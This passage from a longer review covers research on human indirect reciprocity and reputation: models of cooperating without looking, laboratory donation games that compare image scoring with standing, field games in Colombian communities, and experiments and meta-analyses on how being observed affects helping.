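Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, found that cooperating without looking can be worthwhile even if the interaction is not repeated. In their model, the partner sees whether the player has looked at the temptation to defect and can leave before the player acts. Suppose the player gets 2 points for cooperating and either 1 or 4 for defecting, depending on the temptation. The partner gains 2 if the player cooperates and loses 8 if the player defects when the temptation is high. Not looking is then worthwhile if the temptation is low in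 at least 67% but fewer than 80% of cases. Above that range, the partner will accept a player who looks, and below it, the partner leaves because a player who does not look would do better to defect.

Hoffman and colleagues extend the idea to audiences by letting the envelope reveal how likely the interaction is to continue. They suggest that people have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can expect them to cooperate even when nobody is watching. Such people would help in private even when they would gain by refusing.

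The theory requires that others can tell when somebody has looked. Hoffman and colleagues argue that hesitation and questions often give people away. This is plausible when a colleague asks how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it. It is less plausible when someone checks whether they are being watched, because if they are not, only the recipient could see them check. The recipient would have to notice and tell others, or the habit would have to show in other situations.

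Experiments have tested the version about costs. A 2016 study by Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people checked the cost of helping less often, and decided faster, when others could see how they made the decision, according to *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024). But FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a failed replication of the study. It was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which retested only one central result from each paper, so the failure may not apply to Jordan's other findings.

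In Engeler and Raihani's own online experiments, participants received 10 pence and could help the victim of an unfair exchange. Helping cost an unknown amount of up to 10 pence, which they could check before deciding. Helpers who did not check the cost were later more trustworthy in a game with another player. In the theory, people avoid looking because it earns them more trust, but the evidence that other players trusted these helpers more was mixed.

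Acting without looking can also make a bad impression. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, asked Americans to judge people who had signed petitions to have someone fired or a product withdrawn from sale. The judges generally preferred signers who had first considered opposing views, and participants considered such views more often when others could see whether they had. People may admire someone for ignoring personal costs but not for ignoring possible harm to others. None of these experiments tested whether people gain trust by not checking for an audience.

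### Predictions that experiments can test

The models disagree about how large the observability effect should be and what should change it.

| Model | Expected observability effect | Prediction that helps identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminators with a fixed rule | None | Only the recipient's record affects help |
| Honest and hypocritical donors | None among honest donors, large among hypocrites | Private help to good recipients falls when private acts become known less often or private encounters become rarer |
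| Appearing generous | Grows with visibility, but more and more slowly | Payment discourages visible help more than hidden help |
| Uncertainty about being alone | Small while people doubt that they are alone | Convincing proof of privacy reduces help |
| Not looking | Small if people can avoid finding out | People check for an audience less often when others can see them checking |

To test the last prediction, an experiment must let participants choose whether to find out if a decision is recorded, and only some of them should know that others will see that choice. Simply telling participants whether the decision is recorded would remove the option of not looking.

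Varying the share of public encounters would test Ohtsuki and colleagues' prediction, but a positive result would not rule out image signalling. If private acts stay on a person's record longer when public encounters are rare, they would also count as more visible in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Offering payment would separate the two models better. For honest and hypocritical donors, payment reduces the cost of helping, so it should never make them less willing to help a good recipient. If payment reduced help when others could see the decision but not when it was hidden, that would favour the signalling model.

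## Laboratory games: do people reward good records, and by which rule?

Two years after the first image-scoring models, Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, had Swiss students play the donation game in an experiment. According to Milinski's later review, eight groups of ten played six rounds, and each student was a donor once and a recipient once per round. Donors could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient gained 4. The experimenters told the students that recipients could never repay them directly. Donors could see each recipient's past choices next to a pseudonym.

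In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average score than those who got nothing. If records made no difference, at least seven groups would show this pattern only about 3.5% of the time. Wedekind and Milinski measured each score relative to the average for the same group and round, so the pattern could not arise just because generous groups had both high scores and frequent gifts. The entry *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication, from 2020, which succeeded.

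Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, ran a longer repeated game with random pairing in large groups. Many donors again responded to what the recipient had done for others, and Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, cite the experiment as evidence that information about past help promotes cooperation. Donors also seemed to apply a norm about how often a recipient should have helped. These norms became similar within a group but differed between groups, so a player with the same record could do well in one group and badly in another. Many models assume that everyone uses the same threshold, and this result suggests that people who interact for long enough may come close to doing so.

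Donors also respond to records from other situations. Milinski describes an experiment that alternated the donation game with a public goods game. Donors gave less often to players who had not contributed to the common pool in the previous round.

Scores seem to work less well when people cannot direct their help at one person. *Groups and scores* (2018) tested several scoring mechanisms with 192 participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players. Cooperation declined, and group scores were no better than individual image scores at preventing this, probably because someone who withholds a contribution from one bad partner also withholds it from the good ones.

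### The player who always refused

A donor who refuses people with poor records may be following image scoring or standing. To distinguish between the two rules, Milinski and three colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2001, with 23 groups. Each group had six participants and a seventh player whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every time.

Suppose Ben is this seventh player and Anna refuses to help him, as both rules recommend. When Carla then meets Anna, Carla should refuse to help her under image scoring but help her under standing. The experimenters could therefore count how often donors refused people in Anna's position and compare the result with each rule's prediction.

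Over 16 rounds, donors refused these people almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. Participants who refused the planted player also made up for it by refusing other people less often. Milinski argues that this would make no sense if they expected others to follow standing. But this argument concerns what participants expected of others, and someone who expects others to hold a refusal against them may still excuse the same refusal in somebody else.

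Twelve of the groups received second-order information and eleven received only first-order information, but their behaviour did not obviously differ. Milinski thinks this is probably because everyone had watched all the earlier interactions. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether second-order information matters to people who would otherwise lack it.

### Two kinds of refusal

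Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, studied how much strangers need to know about one another in order to cooperate. Later researchers disagree about which side their experiment supports. Milinski says the results resembled his own, while Swakman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that second-order information may promote cooperation. Both could be right, since such information might raise cooperation overall without making donors excuse justified refusals.

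The choices themselves are more informative. Gaudeul and colleagues recalculated them from the original data and ran a similar experiment in Göttingen with 168 participants. Groups of 12 played 11 rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. Helping gave the recipient €2.50 and cost the donor €0.50 or €1, depending on the group. From the third round, donors saw the recipient's last act and what the person affected by that act had done before. The table gives the share of donors who helped, with the cost of helping as a fraction of the benefit in brackets.

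| What the recipient last did | Gaudeul and colleagues (1/5) | Gaudeul and colleagues (2/5) | Bolton and colleagues (1/5) | Bolton and colleagues (3/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 86% | 82% | 91% | 66% |
| Helped a refuser | 85% | 69% | 77% | 50% |
| Refused a helper | 47% | 47% | 50% | 26% |
| Refused a refuser | 49% | 40% | 71% | 31% |

If most donors followed standing, people who had refused a refuser would receive far more help than people who had refused a helper. The difference is small in three of the four columns, and in one of those three, people who had refused a helper received more help. The large gap in the remaining column, 50% against 71%, comes from 17 decisions.

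These percentages could mislead, because refusals are more common in uncooperative groups, whose members help less whoever the recipient is. Gaudeul and colleagues avoided this problem in rounds 5 and 11 by asking all participants what they would do with each of the four kinds of recipient. In round 11, when helping was cheap, 43% would have helped someone who had refused a helper, and 42% would have helped someone who had refused a refuser. When helping was more expensive, the figures were 44% and 38%. On average, then, donors were no more willing to help someone whose refusal had been justified.

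The averages hide considerable variety. The next table counts the participants who chose each strategy in round 11, out of 84 at each cost.

| Strategy | Cost 1/5 of benefit | Cost 2/5 of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 23 | 25 |
| Refuse anyone who last refused | 21 | 25 |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 11 | 5 |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 13 | 6 |
| Help nobody | 6 | 12 |
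| Anything else | 10 | 11 |

Forty-six players are image-scoring discriminators, who refuse anyone whose last act was a refusal. Another 16 follow the standing rule and excuse justified refusals, while 19 do the reverse and refuse people only if their refusal was justified. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that these 19 may want to encourage others to forgive. In the averages, the groups of 16 and 19 cancel each other out.

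Some of these 35 participants may just have made mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues estimate that participants departed from their own strategy about 7.5% of the time. At that rate, mistakes would make about nine people at each cost appear to distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. The actual numbers were 24 when helping cost less and 11 when it cost more, so mistakes could explain most of the second figure but not the first. Also, of the 31 participants who chose one of these two strategies in round 5, 21 chose the same one in round 11, which random mistakes would rarely produce.

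Gaudeul and colleagues' model predicts the first four strategies in the table, which account for 81% of participants at the lower cost and 73% at the higher. Two of the four are unconditional help and image scoring, which one would expect to find whether or not the model was right, so these figures support it less than they seem to. The model also predicts that people who never help will disappear from a cooperative population. In the experiment, most of them kept refusing to help, and they made up 14% of participants at the higher cost.

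### Looking behind a refusal

Swakman and colleagues let donors choose whether to see second-order information. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, with partners and roles drawn at random. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250, and 300 points were worth €1. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of these decisions to see the record the recipient had seen when making it. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

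Donors who could request extra information did so in about a third of their decisions, though less often when they had to pay for it. They mostly asked about refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it was not. They asked most often about recipients with mixed records, so they seem to have used the extra information as a tie-breaker.

It also changed what they did. Among donors who checked the record of someone the recipient had refused, the odds of helping were about 16 times higher if that person had refused three times than if that person had helped three times. Among donors who checked the record of someone the recipient had helped, the odds of helping were higher if that person had been helpful, but by a factor of less than three. So these donors largely behaved as standing prescribes, and showed only a slight tendency to disapprove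 of help given to the undeserving, as stern judging requires.

Swakman and colleagues classified 131 of the 160 participants by strategy. The largest group looked only at whether the recipient had helped, so the experiment doesn't show that most people follow standing. These participants helped 4% of recipients with three refusals and 81% of those with three acts of help. A substantial minority also responded to second-order information, all but one of them to information about refusals. A few players, called "cautious defectors" in the paper, looked only at their own record. They helped 60% of the time when their own record was poor and 15% after helping twice in a row. In theory, such players can invade a population of image scorers. They were rare here, but the experiment was a single game with no selection between generations.

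On average, donors helped 48% of the time without second-order information, 51% when they had to pay for it and 60% when it was free. With so few groups, these differences were not statistically significant. But when the information was free, helping held up until the last few rounds, while it declined in the other two conditions.

People may excuse justified refusals only when the evidence is both strong and easy to use, which would explain why donors did so here and not in the other experiments. In the 2001 experiment, the evidence against the planted player was overwhelming, but donors had to combine it with a lot of other information, which Swakman and colleagues think can overload people. The Göttingen display was simple but showed only one act by the person refused, and a single refusal is weak evidence that somebody deserves no help. Swakman and colleagues showed up to three acts,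 and only to donors who had asked. Another possible explanation is that donors who ask are the ones who already care about the answer. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same three-act record to everyone.

### Neither good nor bad

The games show whom people help, which is only indirect evidence of how they judge others. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people about their judgements directly. They recruited three separate samples of 200 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The first sample read about a restaurant worker whose colleague asks them to take over a night shift. The colleague is either hard-working and always willing to cover for others, or often takes time off for selfish reasons. The second sample read about a neighbour asking for personal advice,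 and the third about a donation game in which the recipient had given either five times out of five or never.

Participants rated how reliable and likeable the donor was and how sympathetic they felt towards him. The three ratings add up to a score between 3 and 15, with 9 as the midpoint. These are the median scores, worked out from the regressions Yamamoto and colleagues report:

| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
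|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating for a justified refusal was exactly at the midpoint in all three samples, and the ratings formed a single cluster in the middle. A mixture of image scorers and followers of standing could also produce a median near the middle, but the ratings should then form two clusters, one low and one high. Participants approved of helping a bad recipient almost as much as helping a good one, which is evidence against stern judging and shunning.

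Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgement and leave the donor's reputation unchanged. If so, a justified refusal does not harm a donor in good standing, and cooperation could be stable. This rule matches one of the leading eight norms. However, the participants knew nothing about the donor's earlier conduct, so a rating of 9 could also mean that they thought him mediocre. In that case, refusing a bad recipient would damage a well-regarded donor's reputation. To find out, researchers would have to describe some donors as admired and others as disliked before the refusal, and see whether their ratings stay the same or move towards the middle.

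Neutral judgements might also partly explain why the games' results conflict. A donor must either help or refuse, so one who feels neutral about Anna has to decide on other grounds, such as the rest of her record or the cost of helping. Small differences in design could then shift the results towards scoring or standing.

### Is image scoring better suited to missing information?

Milinski attributes the popularity of image scoring to how little information it needs. Under the standing rule, Carla may have to trace a chain of earlier refusals to learn whether Anna's was justified, and one missing encounter can leave her unable to decide. Under image scoring, a person with 20 acts of help and five refusals has a score of +15, which stays well above zero even if Carla has missed a few of those acts. Milinski suggests that standing may have failed so often in the past that people came to prefer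 the cruder rule.

However, the chain is usually short where most people cooperate, because it ends at the first act of help. If 20% of acts are refusals, spread at random, Carla has to look past the person Anna refused only one time in five, and past the next person only one time in 25. People can also stop after looking one step back, as donors had to in Swakman and colleagues' experiment.

Participants in the 2001 experiment were not missing information either, since they had watched everything. To explain their behaviour, Milinski has to assume that they brought a habit into the laboratory from everyday life, where people usually know less. That may be true, but the experiment does not test it. The explanation that second-order information takes effort to use has more direct support, because donors asked for it less often when it cost as little as 5 points.

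Private opinions may be a better reason to expect image scoring in everyday life, because under that rule disagreement about a recipient does not lead to disagreement about the donor. These experiments cannot show whether this matters to people, because participants all saw the same accurate records.

### Reputations in four Colombian communities

Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, studied 496 adults in four rural Colombian communities where people already knew one another. Each participant saw photographs of the other adults in their community and put tokens on those of people they considered especially generous or selfish. Participants then played three games for real money.

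In the giving game, participants received coins worth about $5 to $8 and could keep them or place them on other people's photographs. In the exploitation game, every photograph started with a coin on it, and participants could take as many as they liked. In the punishment game, they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone's earnings by 4,000. Nobody in the community could find out who had given, taken or punished, so players' choices could not improve their own reputations.

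Participants gave mostly to people they considered generous, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85 in the four communities. They took less from these people than from those they considered selfish. They also punished people they considered selfish, but punishment in the smallest community was too rare to show whether this held there.

Much of this may be direct reciprocity. Recipients tended to rate the people who gave to them in the game as generous, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.72, even though the recipients could not know about the gifts. Redhead and colleagues reasonably infer that the games reflect existing relationships. We think of our friends as generous, and give to them, because they are generous to us.

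Indirect reciprocity requires people to treat someone according to their wider reputation, so Redhead and colleagues also estimated how the community as a whole treated each person, after allowing for these relationships between pairs. People with a general reputation for generosity still received more coins and lost fewer, and people with a reputation for selfishness received more punishment. In the lowland community, the correlation between a general reputation for generosity and receiving coins was 0.66.

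Contrary to expectation, how much people gave overall was not reliably related to how much they received or how generous the community thought they were. If giving in the game is a fair measure of everyday generosity, this is a problem for indirect reciprocity, which requires that helping earns a good reputation. But a single confidential game may be a poor measure, especially since many poorer people could not afford to give much and still received coins. The study also cannot separate scoring from standing, because it did not record why people had a reputation for selfishness. Some may have refused everyone, while others may have refused only people who deserved it.

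### Small stakes and student samples

In the Göttingen experiment, only one round counted for payment, and participants had an even chance of being the donor in it. Each decision to help was shown on screen as costing €1, but it cost less than 5 cents on average. A donation cost about 67 cents in Swakman and colleagues' experiment and 2 francs in Wedekind and Milinski's. These amounts are small enough that people can afford to express approval or disapproval, so the games are better evidence of whose conduct people approve of than of how much they would give up to reward it.

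Cost affects whether people help. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, 86% of donors helped when the cost was a fifth of the benefit and 46% when it was three-fifths. That comparison doesn't show what would happen if both cost and benefit were a hundred times larger. People might then check more carefully whether a refusal was justified, since a wrong judgement would cost someone more. They might also look harder for an excuse not to help, such as a single refusal by the recipient.

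The samples are narrow too. In Göttingen, 95% of participants were students, nearly half of whom studied economics, and the average age in Swakman and colleagues' experiment was under 23. The Japanese participants were in their forties on average, but they had no money at stake. The students also met as strangers, under pseudonyms or without names, and could not explain their choices. In everyday life, Anna can tell Carla why she refused Ben, so Carla doesn't have to trace his record. But this also gives Anna a reason to make Ben sound worse than he is.

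## Laboratory experiments that vary whether decisions are recorded

Most of the games described so far recorded every choice. When Anna helps Ben, who has a good record, she may want to reward him or to improve her own score, and her choice looks the same either way. Experimenters can separate these motives by recording only some people's decisions.

### Hiding half of the scores

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, took this approach with students in Zurich. Each of the five sessions had 16 players, who played 80 periods with random partners and roles. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15, and 10 points were worth one Swiss franc. A player's score showed how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor.

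In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, donors could see the scores of only half the players at any time. Each player had a visible score in either the first 40 periods or the last 40, and everyone knew this from the start, so nobody had reason to feel disadvantaged over the whole experiment. Engelmann and Fischbacher compare the players with hidden scores to short-term visitors in a small town, who have heard gossip about the locals but will leave before gossip about themselves can spread.

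A donor with a hidden score cannot build a reputation, so if such donors still favour recipients with good scores, they must have some other reason. If donors with visible scores help the same kind of recipient more than donors with hidden scores do, the difference measures the effect of being able to build a reputation.

| | Recipient's score visible | Recipient's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score visible** | 74% helped | 69% helped |
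| **Donor's score hidden** | 37% helped | 32% helped |

Making the donor's own score visible raised helping by 37 percentage points with either kind of recipient. The increase appeared in all five sessions and ranged from 26 to 50 points. If visibility made no difference, all five sessions would show an increase only about one time in 32.

Making the recipient's score visible raised helping by only 5 points, but this understates how much donors cared about records. Donors who reward good records shift help from recipients with bad records to those with good ones, which may not change the average rate of helping. The next table shows the chance that a typical donor helped recipients with different scores, calculated from Engelmann and Fischbacher's regression.

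| Recipient's acts of help in last five turns | Donor's score hidden | Donor's score visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 44% |
| 2 | 11% | 56% |
| 3 | 22% | 68% |
| 4 | 38% | 78% |
| 5 | 57% | 86% |

Donors whose own scores were hidden clearly rewarded recipients with good records. Engelmann and Fischbacher describe this as the first laboratory evidence of indirect reciprocity by people who had no reputation to gain.

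Donors with visible scores discriminated less between good and bad recipients. Their helping rose by 42 points between the worst and best recipients in the table, compared with 52 for donors with hidden scores. This fits the objection that image scoring gives donors a reason to help bad recipients too. Games that record every choice, such as Wedekind and Milinski's, therefore probably understate how strongly people would discriminate if their own reputation were not at stake.

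### Help with nothing to gain

When both scores were hidden, donors still helped 32% of the time. They could not have been responding to the recipient's record or trying to improve their own. Some students may have wanted to help whoever they met, or thought it wasteful to deny somebody 15 points to save 6.

Donors might also have hoped to encourage cooperation in the group and benefit from it later. That motive should weaken as the end approaches, but Engelmann and Fischbacher found that helping fell only in the last two periods, and mainly among donors with visible scores. The 32% is an average of sessions that ranged from 13% to 47%, so it is a poor estimate of how often people in general help when nobody can respond.

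The experimenters could also see who had helped. Engelmann and Fischbacher acknowledge that students may have wanted to look good to them, or may have protected their reputation out of everyday habit. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, people should not help in private if those acts can never become known. The 32% helping rate must therefore come from a wish to impress the experimenters, everyday habit, or some real generosity.

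Donors treated recipients with hidden scores almost as well as the average recipient with a visible score, even though people help less when their own scores are hidden. Donors may have reasoned that the two groups contained the same sort of people. Everyone switched groups halfway through, so over the whole experiment both groups contained the same people.

### Four out of five

Donors barely distinguished between recipients who had helped four times out of five and those who had helped every time. Engelmann and Fischbacher's payoff figures imply that players received help in about 43% of cases with a visible score of 3, 64% with a score of 4 and 66% with a score of 5. Raising a score from 4 to 5 therefore cost 0.6 points per period on average and earned back only about 0.1. A score of 4 was the most profitable in every session.

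Many students seem to have worked this out. Visible scores were most often 4, while hidden scores were most often 0. Donors helped more when their visible score fell below 4 and less when it rose above 4, but did not do this when their score was hidden. They were managing their own record, like the players in the 1998 simulations who helped only while their score was below a limit.

Engelmann and Fischbacher could classify individuals because everyone played both with a visible score and with a hidden one. Of the 80 students, 43 helped at least twice as often when their score was visible. Twenty of these never helped when it was hidden, much like the hypocritical donors in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model. Eight of those 20 were among the 39 students overall who clearly favoured recipients with better scores. The other 12 helped only for their own reputation and did not clearly reward good records.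 They closely resemble the players who, according to Leimar and Hammerstein, would invade a population of image scorers.

Students who helped at least twice as often when their decisions were visible, and did not clearly reward good records, earned 1.23 times their session's average. Those who rewarded good records and responded little or not at all to visibility earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that selection would favour the first type and eventually undermine cooperation.

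But part of this advantage comes from the design. Each student was a donor about 20 times while their score was hidden. Refusing every time, instead of helping at the average rate, saved about 40 points, compared with the roughly 190 points the average student earned in the whole game. In the 1998 models with full information, donors cannot refuse in secret. A closer test of Leimar and Hammerstein's argument is whether ignoring other people's records itself raises earnings. Students who ignored them earned more than students who rewarded good records, but the difference was not statistically significant.

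### Names that carry over

A reputation built in one game can also bring help in another. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, studied this with 114 students, who played both the donation game and a public goods game in groups of six. In the public goods game, each player could put 2.50 German marks into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among all six. A contributor got back only 0.83 marks of each 2.50, so contributing was a loss unless it brought a later benefit. In the donation game, donors could see whether the recipient had contributed to the pool.

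In the ten groups that alternated between the two games, contributions stayed high over eight rounds of the public goods game. The other nine groups played all eight of these rounds first, and their contributions declined, as usually happens in this game. Yet their contributions were also recorded, and players who had refused to contribute were later refused help more often. Either the players had not realised that this would happen, or a distant penalty mattered less to them than one due in the next round.

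All 19 groups then played four more rounds of the public goods game. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more donation rounds would follow. Contributions fell sharply in those groups but not in the rest, where donors might still look at a player's record.

This result fits reputation concern, but besides changing the value of a reputation, the announcement let players know what the rest of the session would consist of, and they may have inferred that the end was near. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) suggested another explanation in *Strategic investment in reputation*. Keeping track of two games might have overloaded people, who cooperated until the second game ended and they could think more clearly about their own interests.

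They therefore kept both games and gave each of 120 students two names, only one of which carried over into the donation game. Ten groups played ten public goods rounds under that name and then five under the other, while ten other groups did the reverse.

| Order of names | Contributed under the name that carried over | Contributed under the name that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over first | 63.0% | 43.7% |
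| Carried over second | 66.0% | 48.2% |

The difference of 18 to 19 points comes from whether the choice could count later. Being seen alone cannot explain it, because the other players saw the choices made under both names. No donation round took place during these 15 rounds, so players were responding to the prospect of one. Contributions also rose when players switched to the name that carried over, so a simple decline over time cannot explain the difference either.

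Nearly half of the players still contributed under the name that did not carry over. Fellow players could see those contributions and might respond by contributing themselves, so this figure does not measure how often people contribute in complete secrecy. Semmann and colleagues think playing the two games side by side may also have raised cooperation generally.

In his dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior*, Semmann (2003) tested whether a reputation also carries over between groups. He had 228 students play the public goods game in one group of six and the donation game in a partly different one. Donors refused people who had not contributed, and it made no difference whether those people had been in the donor's own public goods group or another. However, 45% of the students said afterwards that they had not been aware whether their partner had been in their public goods group. They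 may have treated outsiders and group members alike because they did not notice which was which.

### Hiding choices from the experimenter

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Dictators often give something, even though the recipient does not know who they are. The economist Elizabeth Hoffman, with McCabe and two other colleagues, suspected that some dictators gave because the experimenter would see their choices. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991) points out that participants may not want the experimenter to think them greedy, or may believe that their choices will affect whether they are invited back.

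They devised a double-blind procedure in which not even the experimenter could find out who had given what. Fourteen dictators sat in one room and 14 recipients in another. A participant serving as monitor handed each dictator a plain envelope. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained only slips. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, took out any ten items and returned the envelope with the other ten inside, so all the envelopes felt equally thick. A recipient who found only paper could not tell whether the dictator had kept the money or never had any.

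About two-thirds of the 36 dictators who had money to divide gave nothing, and 84% gave a dollar at most. Only two gave half. Offers were lower than in every other version that Hoffman and colleagues compared except one, where the difference was not statistically significant. In that version, dictators had earned their role in a quiz and made their offer as a seller naming a price.

That exception suggests that people also give less when they feel entitled to the money, even if the experimenter knows what they do. The double-blind sessions also differed from the others in ways besides secrecy. The boxes and blank slips made privacy very conspicuous, which dictators may have taken as a hint that keeping the money was normal. Some recipients were bound to get nothing anyway, which may have made a selfish choice easier to excuse. At least one later paper reported dictator experiments in which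 the experimenter's knowledge had no effect, and attributed such differences to the written instructions.

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999) report in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* that more than 60% of dictators in later double-blind games still kept everything and none gave half. They had argued that when dictators feel less distant from others, everyday norms of reciprocity influence them, even though nobody in the game can reciprocate. Bohnet and Frey dispute that explanation in a comment with the same title.

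The experimenter's knowledge might therefore account for some of the 32% in Zurich, but we cannot work out how much by comparing the two games, because a dictator's dollar is worth one dollar to the recipient, whereas a donor in Zurich gave up 6 points to provide 15. Semmann and colleagues did hide players' identities from the experimenters, by having students connect their decision boxes with identical cables picked from a tangled bunch. Contributions under the name that did not carry over still averaged 44% to 48%, so people can cooperate even when experimenters cannot identify them, at least when fellow players see the choices.

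### Punishing in front of an audience

People who care about their reputation should do more of whatever an audience rewards, including acts that harm someone. In the petition experiments by Jordan and Kteily, participants could sign a real petition to have someone fired or a product withdrawn. Another participant from the same political party then decided how much of 50 cents to share with them. This second participant knew whether the first had signed in one condition, and knew nothing about the first participant's choices in another.

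| Participants | Audience | Signed when unrecorded | Signed when recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Weakly partisan | 19% | 23% |
| Republicans | Weakly partisan | 22% | 27% |
| Democrats | Strongly partisan | 19% | 30% |
| Republicans | Strongly partisan | 15% | 25% |

The differences of 4 and 5 points with weakly partisan audiences fell just short of statistical significance, while the larger differences with strongly partisan audiences were clearly significant. Jordan and Kteily had found in separate samples that strong partisans also rewarded signing more. They gave signers about 10 or 11 cents more than non-signers, while weak partisans gave signers about 6 cents more. So people signed more readily for the audiences that rewarded it more. But the two kinds of audience were in separate studies, and the Democrats in those studies considered different petitions, so something else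 may have contributed.

A few cents seems a small return for publicly calling for someone to lose their job, so participants probably cared about the audience's opinion as well as its money. Bénabou and Tirole's model allows for both motives. The money may still have mattered by making the audience's approval or disapproval concrete.

### A stranger in the next cubicle

*Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020) tested whether being watched leads people to conserve energy and found no effect. The study was a registered report, so the researchers fixed the hypothesis, sample size and main analysis in advance, and the journal committed to publishing the result whatever it was. A null result from such a study deserves more weight than one from an experiment with a flexible analysis.

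Participants made 40 simulated trips, choosing between a car and a bicycle each time. Choosing the bicycle meant waiting 10 to 30 seconds longer for the next trip, and participants could leave once they had finished. Choosing the car switched on 4 or 12 lamps on the desk, which wasted real electricity. A second participant sat in the next cubicle listening to music. For 92 of the 176 people making trips, the experimenters had removed the wall between the cubicles, so the listener could see the screen and the lamps. The people making the trips knew that the listener understood what the lamps meant.

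Participants whom the listener could see chose the bicycle 61.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for those behind a wall. Afterwards, everyone could give up to €2 of their pay to an environmental organisation. They gave an average of €0.51 with the wall removed and €0.52 with it in place. Gifts to the listener were also nearly the same, at €0.46 and €0.48.

Lange and colleagues planned for a fairly large effect. They had a 95% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation but only a 37% chance of detecting one of a fifth of a standard deviation, and the average effect across studies of helpful behaviour is small. But an effect anywhere near the 37 points in Zurich is very unlikely in this setting, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 12 percentage points in bicycle choices to a rise of about 4.

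The manipulation worked, in that participants without a wall felt less private and their listeners said they could see much more. But these listeners rated their own attention at only 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, so participants may have felt that nobody was really interested.

The design also gave observed participants a reason to choose the car. Every car trip shortened their time beside a stranger, so being watched may have made them want both to look good and to leave. They chose slightly faster than unobserved participants, averaging 0.53 seconds instead of 0.62, which fits a wish to get away but could have other causes. Lange and colleagues note that many real choices have the same structure. For example, sorting rubbish in a cafeteria takes longer than throwing everything into one bin, and other people are there the whole time.

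Participants also had little to gain from a good impression. Listeners could give them up to €2 at the end, but participants who had chosen the bicycle more often received hardly any more, and participants expected about the same gift with or without the wall (€0.35 and €0.33). In Zurich, by contrast, a visible score affected how much help a player received for 40 periods. The donations were an even weaker test because they were part of a questionnaire after the task, and listeners had to guess how much the other person had given them, so a generous gift was unlikely to earn much credit.

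The null result is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an observer reliably makes people behave better, but it is much weaker evidence about decisions that others will notice and can reward. Lange and colleagues suggest telling an observer in another room how often a participant chose the bicycle, so that participants could no longer shorten the observation by choosing the car. They cite an earlier experiment by Vesely and Klöckner in which participants decided on environmental donations in private but knew that others would later learn of them. This knowledge had a large effect, but only among participants who had been led to believe that large donations were normal, and each condition had only 34 participants.

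A better test would tell participants beforehand whether an observer will learn of their choice and whether that observer can reward it, and would vary the two separately. If people conserved more only when the observer could reward them, this would suggest material self-interest. If they conserved more whenever an observer would learn of their choice, even one who could not reward them, a wish to be well thought of would be the better explanation.

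## Meta-analyses of observability and the dispute over pictures of eyes

Recording people's choices raised helping by 37 percentage points in Zurich, but being in view of a stranger had no detectable effect on the bicycle choices that Lange and colleagues studied. Researchers use meta-analyses to combine many such results, estimate the average effect and find out what makes it larger or smaller. The broadest meta-analysis on this subject is *Does observability affect prosociality?* by Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018).

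One meta-analysis combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. Each effect compares people whose identity or behaviour was more visible with a control group. The average correlation between being observed and helping was r = 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175).

Squaring the correlation gives about 0.02, so being observed accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much people help. With two groups of equal size, the observed group's average would be about 0.28 standard deviations higher (d = 0.28). If helping is a yes-or-no decision and half of all participants help, this means that about 57% of observed people help, compared with 43% of unobserved people. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the one in Zurich.

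### How much the effect varies

Differences in the true effects account for 99% of the variation between the results, leaving 1% to chance differences between samples. The first figure is bound to be high when some samples are very large, so the estimated spread of the true effects is more informative. Their standard deviation is 0.18, larger than the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, observation reduces helping in about one setting in five, and the correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere between −0.21 and 0.46.

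Settings differ so much that a study of 100 people gets about three-quarters as much weight as a study of 100,000, so the huge number of participants adds less precision than one might expect.

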